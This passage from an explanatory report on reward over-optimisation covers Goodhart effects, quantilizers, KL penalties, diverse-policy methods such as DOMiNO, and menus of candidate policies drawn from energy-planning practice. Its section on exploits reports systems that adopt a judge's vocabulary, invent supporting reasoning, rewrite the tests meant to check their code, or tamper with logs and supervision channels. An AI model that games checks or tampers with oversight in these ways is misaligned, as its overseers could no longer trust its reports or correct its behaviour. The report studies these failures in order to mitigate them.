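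Their main theorem shows how far a correlation of r can be trusted. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The χ² divergence is another measure of distance, equal to the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the new policy's outputs. It is large when the new policy strongly favours outputs that were rare under the reference policy. Neither paper applies this theorem to Wahi's example, but doing so is simple. For proxy A at λ = 6, the theorem guarantees a true reward of at least 0.60, and the actual value is 0.67. At λ = 20 it guarantees only 0.29, slightly less than the reference policy achieves. For a policy that always produces e, it guarantees nothing. To use the theorem, developers would have to estimate r from a sample of ordinary behaviour that people have judged carefully.

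In tasks with many steps, measuring how far a policy is from a reference policy would also require comparing the situations the two policies reach. In a blood sugar simulation, for example, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions very similar to the reference policy's, but it led to blood sugar levels far outside the healthy range.

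### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Errors of the same size can have opposite effects, so a proxy's accuracy is an incomplete guide to its quality. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which outputs become more likely during reinforcement learning. They found that an error that puts an output's score below the policy's current average usually does no harm unless that output is actually the best one, because training makes low-scoring outputs less likely.

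An error on a very unlikely output is also harmless, provided that training is short enough. This is compatible with the example of proxy A, where errors on rare outputs caused the damage, because the theorem's definition of "very unlikely" becomes stricter as training gets longer or the error gets larger. The theorem doesn't cover best-of-n sampling, which can find a rare output by taking enough samples.

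Some errors in a proxy reward can help training. Suppose a policy produces a mediocre answer worth 0.5 with probability 30%, an excellent one worth 1 with probability 1%, and answers worth 0 the rest of the time. In the simplest version of the theory, training pushes an answer up at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. With accurate scores, the average is 0.16, so the mediocre answer gets a push of 0.102 and the excellent one 0.008. The policy soon concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer gets a positive push.

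Shang and colleagues argue that giving partial credit in tasks such as programming can slow learning if the system starts out much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones. Their theory covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact calculations of each training step. In experiments with real language models, measures of reward-model quality that accounted for the harm of each error usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but the prediction was sometimes still weak.

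### Exploits in current systems

Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic optimiser revised the prompt of a language model that looked for defects, and a second model judged the first model's explanations. One revision raised the explanations' pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary and its precision in identifying defects hadn't changed. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led the optimiser to remove correct compliance rules.

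The first incident is a clear exploit, but it is not over-optimisation in the strict sense, because measured task performance stayed level instead of falling. It also involved no change to the model's parameters, so developers who watch for exploits only during training could miss one that arises when they revise a prompt or select among answers.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts exploits by what they take advantage of. Some systems write longer or more flattering answers because such answers tend to score higher. Others guess an answer and invent reasoning to support it, and a checker that looks only at the final result can't distinguish this from a real solution. Systems that can use tools may rewrite the tests meant to check their code, or tamper with the logs and other channels people use to supervise them.

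Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiment to capture a policy that actively manipulates its own score, because their models weren't capable enough to do so. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that were. A smooth curve fitted to weaker models is poor evidence about how much optimisation is safe for a system that can edit its own tests.

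## What would the planning results predict for AI trained on a proxy reward?

The planners' methods apply directly to very small AI tasks, because choosing a policy for such a task is the same mathematical problem as choosing an energy system. This shared structure suggests what planning experience predicts for AI in general and where the comparison fails. The predictions are inferences that researchers apparently haven't tested, though they have tested some related ideas.

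### A policy as a list of visit frequencies

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of a task with several steps. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and determines how likely each next state is. Later rewards count for less because the model multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1.

A policy then amounts to a list of numbers d(s, a), one for each state s and action a. Each number is the share of its time that the system spends in that state taking that action, with later steps again counting for less. The list is the policy's *occupancy measure*, and the policy's average reward is the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a), where r(s, a) is the reward for the action. Finding the best policy means solving

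maximise Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), subject to d(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s,
Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′).

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The last line only requires that the time spent in a state match the rate at which the system starts there or arrives there. Everything is linear, as in the planners' models. If V* is the highest average reward, one more linear constraint gives the near-optimal set:

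Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) ≥ (1 − ε)V*.

*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) defines the set in almost the same way, but the slack is a fixed amount of reward instead of a percentage.

Suppose a cleaning robot starts in the kitchen, with γ at 0.9. At each step it either cleans the room it is in, which earns 0.88 in the kitchen and 1 in the hall, or moves to the other room, which earns nothing. Moving to the hall and staying there earns 0.9 on average, because the first step earns nothing and counts for a tenth of the total. Staying in the kitchen earns 0.88, and shuttling between the rooms earns 0. These three policies are the corners of a triangle that contains every possible occupancy measure. With 5% slack, the near-optimal set is a thin strip along the side that joins the hall policy to the kitchen policy. If a child is asleep next to the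 hall and the reward leaves out noise, the kitchen policy plays the same role as the all-solar plan.

Averaging works here too, as long as one averages the policies' visit frequencies and not their rules for choosing actions. With the two cleaning policies averaged this way, the robot spends half its time cleaning the kitchen and earns 0.89. It does this by leaving the kitchen with a probability of 1 in 11 at each step and never returning. If the rules were averaged instead, the robot would toss a coin at each step, leave much sooner and spend only 18% of its time in the kitchen.

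### Why the true reward turns down

In larger tasks the triangle becomes a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape with many dimensions. Its corners come from policies that always take the same action in a given state. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this shape to explain over-optimisation.

Because a reward is linear in the visit frequencies, it rises fastest in one fixed direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two disagree. If the angle is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the polytope, optimisation improves both at first. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it can go no further in the proxy's direction, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. The true reward may fall in that direction. Each new face turns the path further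 from the proxy's direction, so the policy has to change more for each further gain in the proxy, and the risk that the true reward will fall grows.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in artificial tasks, including grids, trees and randomly generated processes. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward peaked and then declined. They drew the rewards at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed proxy would fail.

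They also proved when a disagreement between two policies matters. Let A score lower than B on the proxy. Some true reward within an angle θ of the proxy prefers A exactly when

(B's proxy score − A's proxy score) / (distance between A and B) < L × sin θ.

The distance is between the two lists of visit frequencies, and L is the length of the proxy's direction vector within the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues used this result as a stopping rule. They assumed an upper limit on θ and stopped training once the proxy gain per unit of distance fell below the threshold. This prevented every decline in their experiments. But because the rule protects against the worst true reward within the limit, it often stops training too early, and it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the real angle exceeds the assumed limit, the rule may offer no protection.

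The same inequality gives a formal reason for showing people near-optimal alternatives, although Karwowski and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. The reason is strongest for the kind of alternatives planners look for, which behave very differently from the optimum but score almost as well. In the robot's case, a true reward only 0.9 degrees away from the proxy could rank the kitchen policy above the hall policy. A true reward would have to be about 60 degrees away to rank shuttling above the hall policy. Designers might be confident that their proxy is off by less than 60 degrees, but they are unlikely to be confident that it is off by less than one degree.

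### What planning experience suggests for AI

If AI policies behave like energy plans, menus should help most when the proxy omits an objective and is nearly flat in the direction that matters for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender is a good example. Its proxy counts revenue and engagement accurately but omits diversity and well-being, and maximising it reduces the true total to 14.1, when 20 is possible. Allowing some slack on the proxy has this effect:

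| Slack | Proxy score | Best true total within the slack | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0% |
| 1% | 14.0 | 16.0 | 32% |
| 5% | 13.4 | 17.9 | 63% |
| 10% | 12.7 | 18.9 | 81% |
| 29% | 10.0 | 20.0 | 100% |

Giving up the first percentage point of the proxy score recovers almost a third of the loss, because the limit on the four quantities is curved and the proxy barely changes near its maximum. A person who valued diversity would find a much better recommender with a proxy score very close to the best.

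Planning experience also suggests that a few distinct policies should help people more than many similar ones. The policies need to differ in behaviour that people care about. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) verified that policies can differ internally while producing identical observable behaviour, so two separately trained systems may be the same option to a user. Policies can also behave differently in ways that are trivial. Shihab and colleagues count 252 equally short routes across a grid of six squares by six, but someone who wants a robot to keep off the carpet needs to see only two of them, one that crosses the carpet and one that doesn't.

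People's choices should also feed into the next round of training, as they did in the simulated Portuguese study. One encouraging result comes from language-model training, where developers can periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, so that drift is penalised relative to the new reference. In theory, k such rounds have the same optimum as a single round with a penalty k times weaker. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found similar proxy scores but significantly higher true reward with the resets. People didn't choose the policies in that experiment. Resetting to a version they had picked might work even better, or much worse if they had picked an exploit, since the next search would start from it.

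There is also an economic argument for waiting until people have chosen. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses systems that predict a yes-or-no outcome. Under certain conditions, building one set of preferences into the training makes the system learn fewer distinctions, and no later adjustment can restore them. For example, a lender's model that learned only to separate good risks from bad under one policy might be useless if the policy changed. But Gans also finds that the advantage of waiting can reverse when people find the extra information hard to use. A menu preserves options but requires someone to choose, so it should be short.

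The last prediction is that people will accept larger losses on the proxy than designers expect. It rests mainly on the Longyearbyen choices, which are weak evidence. A simpler reason to believe it for AI is that somebody eventually has to pay extra energy costs, whereas a user loses nothing when a reward model's score drops unless the behaviour also gets worse.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether letting people choose from a menu of policies trained on a flawed proxy reduces over-optimisation. The closest work is on training for variety. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for policies whose range of behaviour reflects doubt about the objective, partly so that developers can later adapt them to individual users. It notes that rewarding randomness, a common way to get variety, gives some probability to every action,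 including very bad ones. A more direct test could use Gao and colleagues' method, with a gold reward model instead of people choosing from the menus.

### When the near-optimal set contains only exploits

All of this assumes that good policies score nearly as well as the best one. Suppose instead that training has produced these candidates, where F is what the system usually did before optimisation:

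| Candidate | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 9.8 | 1 |
| C | 9.6 | 2 |
| D | 9.2 | 8 |
| E | 9 | 9 |
| F | 6 | 6 |

With a slack of 5%, the floor is 9.5 and the near-optimal set contains A, B and C, all exploits. The best true score in this set is 2, which is worse than F's. With a slack of 10%, the floor drops to 9, the set also includes D and E, and the best true score rises to 9.

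Following the familiar advice to search widely can also shrink the set of candidates. Suppose a longer search finds G, with a proxy score of 20 and a true score of 0. A 10% slack then puts the floor at 18, which leaves G as the only candidate. Getting E back would take a slack of 55%, and finding another candidate with an even higher proxy score would make that too small.

In AI training, the best score is just the highest that anyone has found so far, and a stronger search can raise it by finding larger errors in the proxy. The near-optimal set is defined by closeness to that score, so it then moves away from the good candidates, even though the task and the proxy have stayed the same. Energy planners don't face this problem, because a solver that finishes a linear model has proved that its plan is the model's cheapest, and a longer search would not find a cheaper one. The model's costs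 may be wrong, but the price of a turbine is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more general result of this kind for fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. Under their conditions, maximising virtually any such objective leads to catastrophe if the system is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes. If those conditions hold, every policy on a menu of the highest-scoring policies from a very strong search could lead to catastrophe.

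### Measuring the slack from the reference

Developers can fix this by setting the minimum score relative to a baseline that doesn't change when the search runs longer. The reference policy is the obvious choice, because they already have it and know roughly how it behaves. In the example, they could accept any candidate that scores at least 3 points more than F. The minimum is then 9, so D and E remain eligible whether or not the search finds G.

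This also avoids a problem with percentages. A reward model's predicted choices depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves those choices unchanged. But if the best score was 10, a 5% slack grows from 0.5 points to 5.5. A better unit is the standard deviation of the proxy score under the reference policy, which Laidlaw and colleagues use in their theorem. A floor set two standard deviations above the reference rules out the same solutions even if every score is shifted or rescaled.

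The fixed floor keeps good candidates eligible, but it also admits the exploits. A, B, C and G all score at least 9, so the person choosing has to reject them. Suppose the menu contains F and three of the six eligible candidates, drawn at random. A perfect chooser gets 8.1 on average, and someone who picks at random gets 4.1, which is worse than keeping F. A chooser who sometimes judges perfectly and otherwise picks at random has to judge perfectly about 47% of the time to do as well as F.

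In planning, a perfect chooser does at least as well with a menu that contains the optimum as with the optimum alone. When the optimum is G, this guarantees only a true score of at least 0. Including the reference, F, raises that minimum to 6.

A varied menu also helps. If A, B and C are versions of one exploit, and D and E are versions of one good policy, a menu with one candidate of each kind always includes D or E. A perfect chooser then gets 8.5 on average. The same chooser would get 6 from a menu of F and the three highest scorers (G, A and B).

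### Quantilizers

Other guards against over-optimisation don't rely on anyone's choice. One is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks the actions that a reference policy might produce by the proxy, then picks at random from the top share q. With q at 10%, this is similar to drawing ten actions from the reference policy and carrying out the one that scores highest on the proxy, except that the quantilizer keeps the reference policy's relative frequencies within the top tenth.

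The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. If p(a) is the probability of an action under the reference policy, the quantilizer gives it a probability Q(a) of at most p(a)/q, since it keeps a share q of the total and scales it up. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a).

As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, choosing from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference policy, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the cost is. The quantilizer also has the highest expected proxy score of any rule that meets the limit for every possible cost. A rule that gave any action a probability above p(a)/q would break the limit if only that action had a cost, so the best rule gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

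Suppose the reference policy produces F 90% of the time, E 5%, D 4%, C 0.5%, B 0.3%, A 0.19% and G 0.01%. A quantilizer with q at 10% never picks F. It picks E half the time, D 40% of the time and G once in a thousand, for an average true score of 7.8. A longer search makes no difference, because G's probability depends on how often the reference policy produces it, not on how high it scores. With q at 1%, only the four exploits remain and the average drops to 1.5. The cost guarantee still holds but is too loose to be useful.

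The method assumes that the reference policy rarely does anything terrible. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends this assumption for systems that learn from a teacher, arguing that the teacher may forget to penalise some failures but shouldn't overlook mistakes they often make themselves. The method also can't select a plan that the reference policy would never produce, however good the plan is.

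Long tasks weaken the protection when harm depends on a combination of decisions. If the system picks separately from the top eighth of options in each of two decisions, it can make a harmful pair of actions 64 times as likely, not 8 times. With ten decisions, each made from the top 10%, the limit rises to ten billion times. A trading system, for example, might make a long series of ordinary trades that together crash a market. If the harm from each decision just adds up, the overall limit stays at 1/q.

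### Penalties for leaving the reference

Developers of language models more often subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, from the proxy reward. *GARDO* (2025) gives the policy that maximises the result, in which each output's probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(proxy score / β). Wahi's most flexible method gives the same policy when λ = 1/β. If the reference policy produces a good output and an exploit equally often, the new policy produces whichever has the higher proxy score more often, even if that is the exploit. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, it doesn't control the direction.

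Unlike a quantilizer, this formula depends on how much higher one output scores than another. In the example, G scores 14 points more than F. With β at 1, this multiplies its odds relative to F by about 1.2 million, enough to raise its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 97%:

| Method | Average true score |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 6.2 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 7.8 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 1.5 |
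| Penalty, β = 3 | 6.4 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.2 |
| Menu with F, perfect chooser | 8.1 |
| Menu with F, blind chooser | 4.1 |

No value of β gives a result noticeably better than 3 here, but the example is unfavourable to the penalty because one rare output has an enormous proxy score. If the developers capped the proxy at 10, the result with β at 1 would be 6.9. The quantilizer does well only because the good candidates make up most of the top 10%.

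*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the penalty method gets close to the best true reward only if the reference policy or the proxy is already good enough, and that weakening the penalty to allow more improvement can bring the exploits back.

Experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues give an idea of how much improvement a penalty leaves unachieved. For every task except language-model training, they also trained policies directly on the true reward, which shows roughly how much improvement over the reference was possible. With the best type and strength of penalty, training on the proxy achieved about 84% of that improvement in the traffic simulation and 86% in the blood sugar simulation, but only 21% in the pandemic simulation. Penalising the difference in visit frequencies worked better than the usual penalty on action probabilities, which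 brought no real improvement over the reference in the pandemic and blood sugar tasks. These results are optimistic because the researchers chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which developers normally can't do.

The pandemic proxy omits political cost. A penalty can prevent extreme lockdowns, but it can't identify which of the remaining policies people would tolerate. People could show this by choosing among them. One simulation is limited evidence, but it fits the prediction that menus should help most when an objective is missing.

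### Combining a menu with a limit on departure

Strictly limiting departure from a reference solution can leave a menu with nothing to choose from. Shihab and colleagues penalised the 252 shortest routes for differing from a chosen reference route and counted those that still scored within 0.01 of the best. The count fell to 16 with a penalty weight of 0.02, to 4 with 0.03 and to 1 with 0.1. All the routes were equally short, so the penalty removed alternatives without improving the original reward.

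A looser limit can rule out strange behaviour and keep the variety. In a small Markov decision process, developers could search for alternatives under two conditions:

d(s, a) ≤ d₀(s, a)/q for every state and action, and Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) ≥ V₀ + m.

Here d₀ and V₀ are the reference policy's visit frequencies and average proxy reward, and m is the improvement developers require, which can be negative if people would accept a lower proxy score for better behaviour. The first condition applies a quantilizer's limit to visits instead of single actions. By the same arithmetic as before, any harm that adds up over visits is at most 1/q times the harm the reference policy causes. Both conditions are linear, so the planners' methods for generating alternatives still apply, including those that measure what the search missed.

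The cleaning robot illustrates the first condition. Suppose the reference policy is the halfway mix of the hall and kitchen policies, and q is 50%, so no visit can be more than twice as frequent as it is under the reference policy. Both pure policies just meet this limit. Shuttling doesn't, because the reference policy never moves from the hall back to the kitchen. A reference policy with some variety therefore leaves people a choice. One that only cleaned the kitchen would have ruled out the hall.

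Developers also have to decide how strongly to optimise. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know beforehand where the true reward will start to fall, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a firm limit on optimisation. Another response is to offer several versions optimised to different strengths. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for best-of-n sampling in which the gain in true score is d(α − βd), where d is now the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose each version has twice the d of the one before. Wherever the true score peaks within the range, one version achieves at least eight ninths of the maximum gain. The worst case is a peak exactly halfway between two versions, which then have 2/3 and 4/3 of the peak's d. Five versions cover a sixteenfold range of d.

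This arrangement needs no estimate of α or β, but somebody has to notice which version is best. The versions also differ only in how far they go. If they all use the same exploit with increasing force, the best option may be the mildest one, and improving on it would require versions that approach the task differently. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes a related method, which trains one policy against a set of plausible proxies so that it doesn't depend on any one of them being right. That protects people who can't judge the options. But like the compromise laptop, a policy that is acceptable under every plausible reward may be nobody's first choice, and the method gives developers no new information about which reward was right.

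## Can an AI system produce a good set when its policies cannot be listed?

The cleaning robot has so few states that developers could write out how often it visits each one and search those frequencies with the planners' methods. They can't do this for a robot whose joints move continuously, or for a language model that has to respond to any text. Researchers instead train or sample a handful of policies and try to make them differ. This can produce useful variety, but researchers can't be sure the set includes every important option.

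### Policies that push each other apart

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, adapted the search for near-optimal alternatives to trained policies. They describe a policy by its *expected features*, which are the average values of some chosen measurements while the policy runs. For a simulated walking figure, the measurements were the positions and velocities of its joints. If ψᵢ is the list of averages for policy i, their method, DOMiNO, looks for a set of policies that

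maximises ½ Σᵢ (distance from ψᵢ to the nearest other ψⱼ)², subject to vᵢ ≥ αv* for every i.

Here vᵢ is the policy's average reward and v* is the best achievable average reward. An α of 0.9 means a slack of 10%. Only the distance to the nearest neighbour counts, so if two policies are nearly identical, their distance from the others adds nothing.

During training, each policy earns a second reward for behaving differently from its nearest neighbour. An action with features φ earns φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ), where ψᵢ is the policy's average features and ψⱼ is its neighbour's. Suppose the cleaning robot's two features are cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the hall. The kitchen policy averages 1 and 0 on them, and the hall policy averages 0 and 0.9. If the hall policy is its nearest neighbour, the kitchen policy earns 1 whenever it cleans the kitchen and loses 0.9 whenever it cleans the hall.

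To enforce the constraint, DOMiNO trains each policy on the diversity reward plus μ times the task reward. The weight μ rises while the policy scores below αv* and falls while it scores above. Because v* is unknown in advance, DOMiNO trains the first policy on the task reward alone and uses its score as an estimate of v*. If that policy exploits errors in the reward, the floor αv* may again exclude every good policy.

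With ten policies and α at 0.9, the simulated figure learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, with its legs spread, and while stamping. Lowering α produced more variety. Zahavy and colleagues also tried fixed weights for the two rewards, but small changes in the weights switched the set between varied policies that performed badly and good policies that were all alike.

DOMiNO doesn't guarantee the most varied set. Maximising distance is not a convex problem, so training can settle on a set that no small change would improve, even though a very different set would be more varied.

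DOMiNO trains all its policies together. Its predecessor, described in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021), added them one at a time, much as Hop, Skip and Jump adds plans. Each new policy had to earn at least 90% of the first policy's reward, and all but one of the walking figure's policies met this requirement. A simulated dog trained without a diversity reward always stood on four legs, but adding the reward led it to find several ways to stand on three.

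The choice of diversity reward made a large difference. One version compared each new policy with the average of the earlier ones, which can fail because opposite features cancel out in the average. Another prepared the set for the worst possible task, and it stopped producing new behaviour after about three policies.

The 2021 paper ends with a proposal very close to MGA. Engineers who want a robot to walk in a certain way usually train it, adjust the reward and train it again. They could instead choose from several ways of walking each time they train it. The paper didn't test this with engineers.

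### Spare policies for changed conditions

Having varied policies measurably helps when conditions change after training. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained sets of five policies for three simulated robots. A policy earned a bonus for behaviour that was easy to tell apart from the others', but only while its task score was close to the best. The researchers then added obstacles, pushed a joint or switched off motors. They ran each policy once in the new conditions and kept the one that scored best.

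The varied sets did at least as well as a single conventional policy in every type of test. Five conventional policies also beat one in all but one type, so part of the benefit came simply from having five tries. The scores of one varied set, for a running robot pushed with increasing force, show how the rest arose (scores closer to zero are better):

| Force of the push | Policy that was best in training | Best of the five |
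|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −72 |
| 100 | −84 | −84 |
| 300 | −424 | −223 |
| 500 | −670 | −284 |
| 700 | −914 | −770 |
| 900 | −1,283 | −1,238 |

The policy with the worst training score, −133, was the best of the five at forces of 500 and 700. A strict 10% slack would have excluded it and kept only the policies that scored −72 and −77. At forces of 300 to 700, this pair would have done no better than the policy with the best training score alone. These figures come from one robot and one disturbance, but they suggest that a tight slack can exclude alternatives that are needed later.

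Zahavy and colleagues ran similar tests with sets of ten DOMiNO policies. They tried each policy ten times in the new conditions, then measured the best one over 40 more runs. Under small disturbances it did about as well as a single conventional policy, and under large ones it scored 1.5 to 2 times as much. Kumar and colleagues' way of combining the rewards could also produce useful sets, but it needed more tuning.

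Kumar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, every near-optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state is the best policy for some changed version of the task. This explains why spare policies help. DeCarolis and colleagues had made a similar point about energy plans, which can be read as optimal under different costs. Full protection would therefore require every near-optimal policy, and five or ten are a small sample.

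These are early results from simulated bodies with simple rewards. A program chose the policy that scored best in the new conditions, so the tests show what an accurate chooser gains when circumstances change. They don't show whether a varied set contains a policy that is better on an objective the reward omits. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability of their policies depends on how well the reward matches what people want. Later research has moved towards language models, where the reward is often in doubt.

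### Variety from doubt about the reward

When a policy is trained on a single reward, always giving the same best answer is optimal. That would be enough if developers knew the reward exactly. The usual ways of adding variety have side effects. Rewarding randomness makes the policy keep giving some bad answers, and according to *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, a bonus for diversity can rank a varied policy with worse answers above a more uniform one with better answers. Training a policy on the best of n sampled answers doesn't require variety, because giving the same top answer n times already earns the maximum.

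The paper proposes replacing the single reward with several possible rewards, each with a probability. Training then maximises

E[ the largest R(yᵢ) among n sampled answers y₁, …, yₙ ],

where the average covers both the possible rewards R and the answers the policy might give. This is the formula that Viappiani and Boutilier use for the value of a menu, except that the policy draws the menu at random. Suppose a user is equally likely to want a short or a long explanation. A policy that always gives the short one satisfies the user half the time. If it gives each kind half the time and the user sees two answers, at least one suits them 75% of the time. A menu with one of each would always suit them, so independent draws waste some of the places.

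The formula can also leave out minorities. Suppose 48% of users want a short explanation, 48% a long one and 4% a diagram. With two answers per user, the optimal policy never draws a diagram, because short and long explanations are likely to satisfy more users. It includes diagrams only when each user gets at least five answers. Developers who care about rare preferences would have to offer more answers or give those preferences more weight than their frequency suggests.

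In one experiment, a small language model learned to solve mathematics problems under four rewards, each requiring a correct answer in a different length range. Standard training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. The new method produced answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate overall. In another experiment, eight automatic judges scored each answer, but only six, three or one of them had the right solution. The new method handled the judges that were wrong better than either standard training or methods that lower an answer's score when the judges disagree.

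The theory covers tasks in which the system gives one response, and the main proofs assume that each possible reward favours a different single answer. The method also needs someone to list the possible rewards, so it can miss preferences that nobody listed, as the laptop menu did.

### How alike are a language model's answers?

The simplest way to get several candidates from a language model is to ask it the same thing several times. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical answers. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

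Using several models helped less than one might expect. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

These scores exaggerate the repetition. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to the same request share a topic, language and format. Even answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after allowing for this. Neither study includes human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether people would vary more.

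For someone building a menu, counting ideas is more informative than measuring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. A menu of five drawn at random would have a 34% chance of containing only river metaphors. It would take 14 draws to have a 95% chance of getting at least one that isn't about a river. Other ideas, such as time as a pickpocket or a glacier, were rare. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so other requests may need fewer draws.

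Rewording the request helps a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models for startling imagery or told them to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%. The similarity scores improved substantially, but the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a rise that could be due to chance.

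Another technique, *verbalized sampling*, has the model list several answers with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as a remedy for the repetitiveness that models learn from raters who prefer familiar text. It may do no better than simply asking for a list. In tests in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for all of them, and 87% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with the probabilities.

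Developers can also train for variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds markers that specify which kind of answer the model should give, much as DOMiNO gives one network the number of the policy it should follow. *PRISM* (2026) aims for similar control and reports that it preserves variety during later training on mathematics and code. This matters for menus because a model that has lost variety in training can't easily recover it when a user asks for more options.

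### Several attempts from a coding agent

Some products already offer users several solutions. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, quotes the company's announcement that its coding agent can produce several responses to one task for the user to pick from. According to a reply in the forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents?*, the editor Cursor sends one request to several models and lets the user apply the result they prefer. There appears to be no sound evidence on whether users of either product choose well or end up with better software.

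In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had an agent make five independent attempts at each of 300 software problems. One attempt per problem solved 58.4 problems on average. The second attempt added 13.1, the third 8.0, the fourth 5.1 and the fifth 3.4, so 88 problems had at least one successful attempt. That is about 50% more than one attempt solved, but a user gets the gain only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. Picking one of the five at random would still solve only 58.4 problems on average.

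Combining different systems also widens the choice. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the pooled fixes of several coding agents included a correct one for 443 of 500 bugs in a standard benchmark, against 396 for the best single system. According to the paper, a fix can pass the available tests and still be wrong, so running the tests isn't always enough to pick out a correct fix.

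Attempts can also fail in similar ways. Li and colleagues found that when all five attempts at a problem failed, the attempts mostly changed the same files. The average overlap was 0.84, where 1 means identical sets of files. The fault may have been in those files, so the overlap doesn't prove that the attempts made the same mistake.

*Multi-Perspective Agentic Program Repair via Code Property Graphs and Temporal Execution Graphs* (2026) gives a clearer example. A program crashes, and one fix adds a check for a missing value, another rewrites a condition to do the same, and a third calls a ready-made function that performs the check. The fixes look different, but all assume that a missing check caused the crash. If the value should never have been missing, all three are based on the same wrong diagnosis.

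### Different programs with the same mistake

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured how often independently written programs fail on the same inputs. The researchers gave 23 models, running in five agent systems, the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had each model write it in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed an initial 200 tests, and the researchers then ran these 48 on a million random inputs.

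Twenty-seven programs never failed. The other 21 often failed together. At least two programs were wrong on 429 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs. The most common mistake was in geometry. The programs needed the smallest circle that contains three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the programming language didn't remove such mistakes. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

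Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and had each group decide by majority vote. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131.

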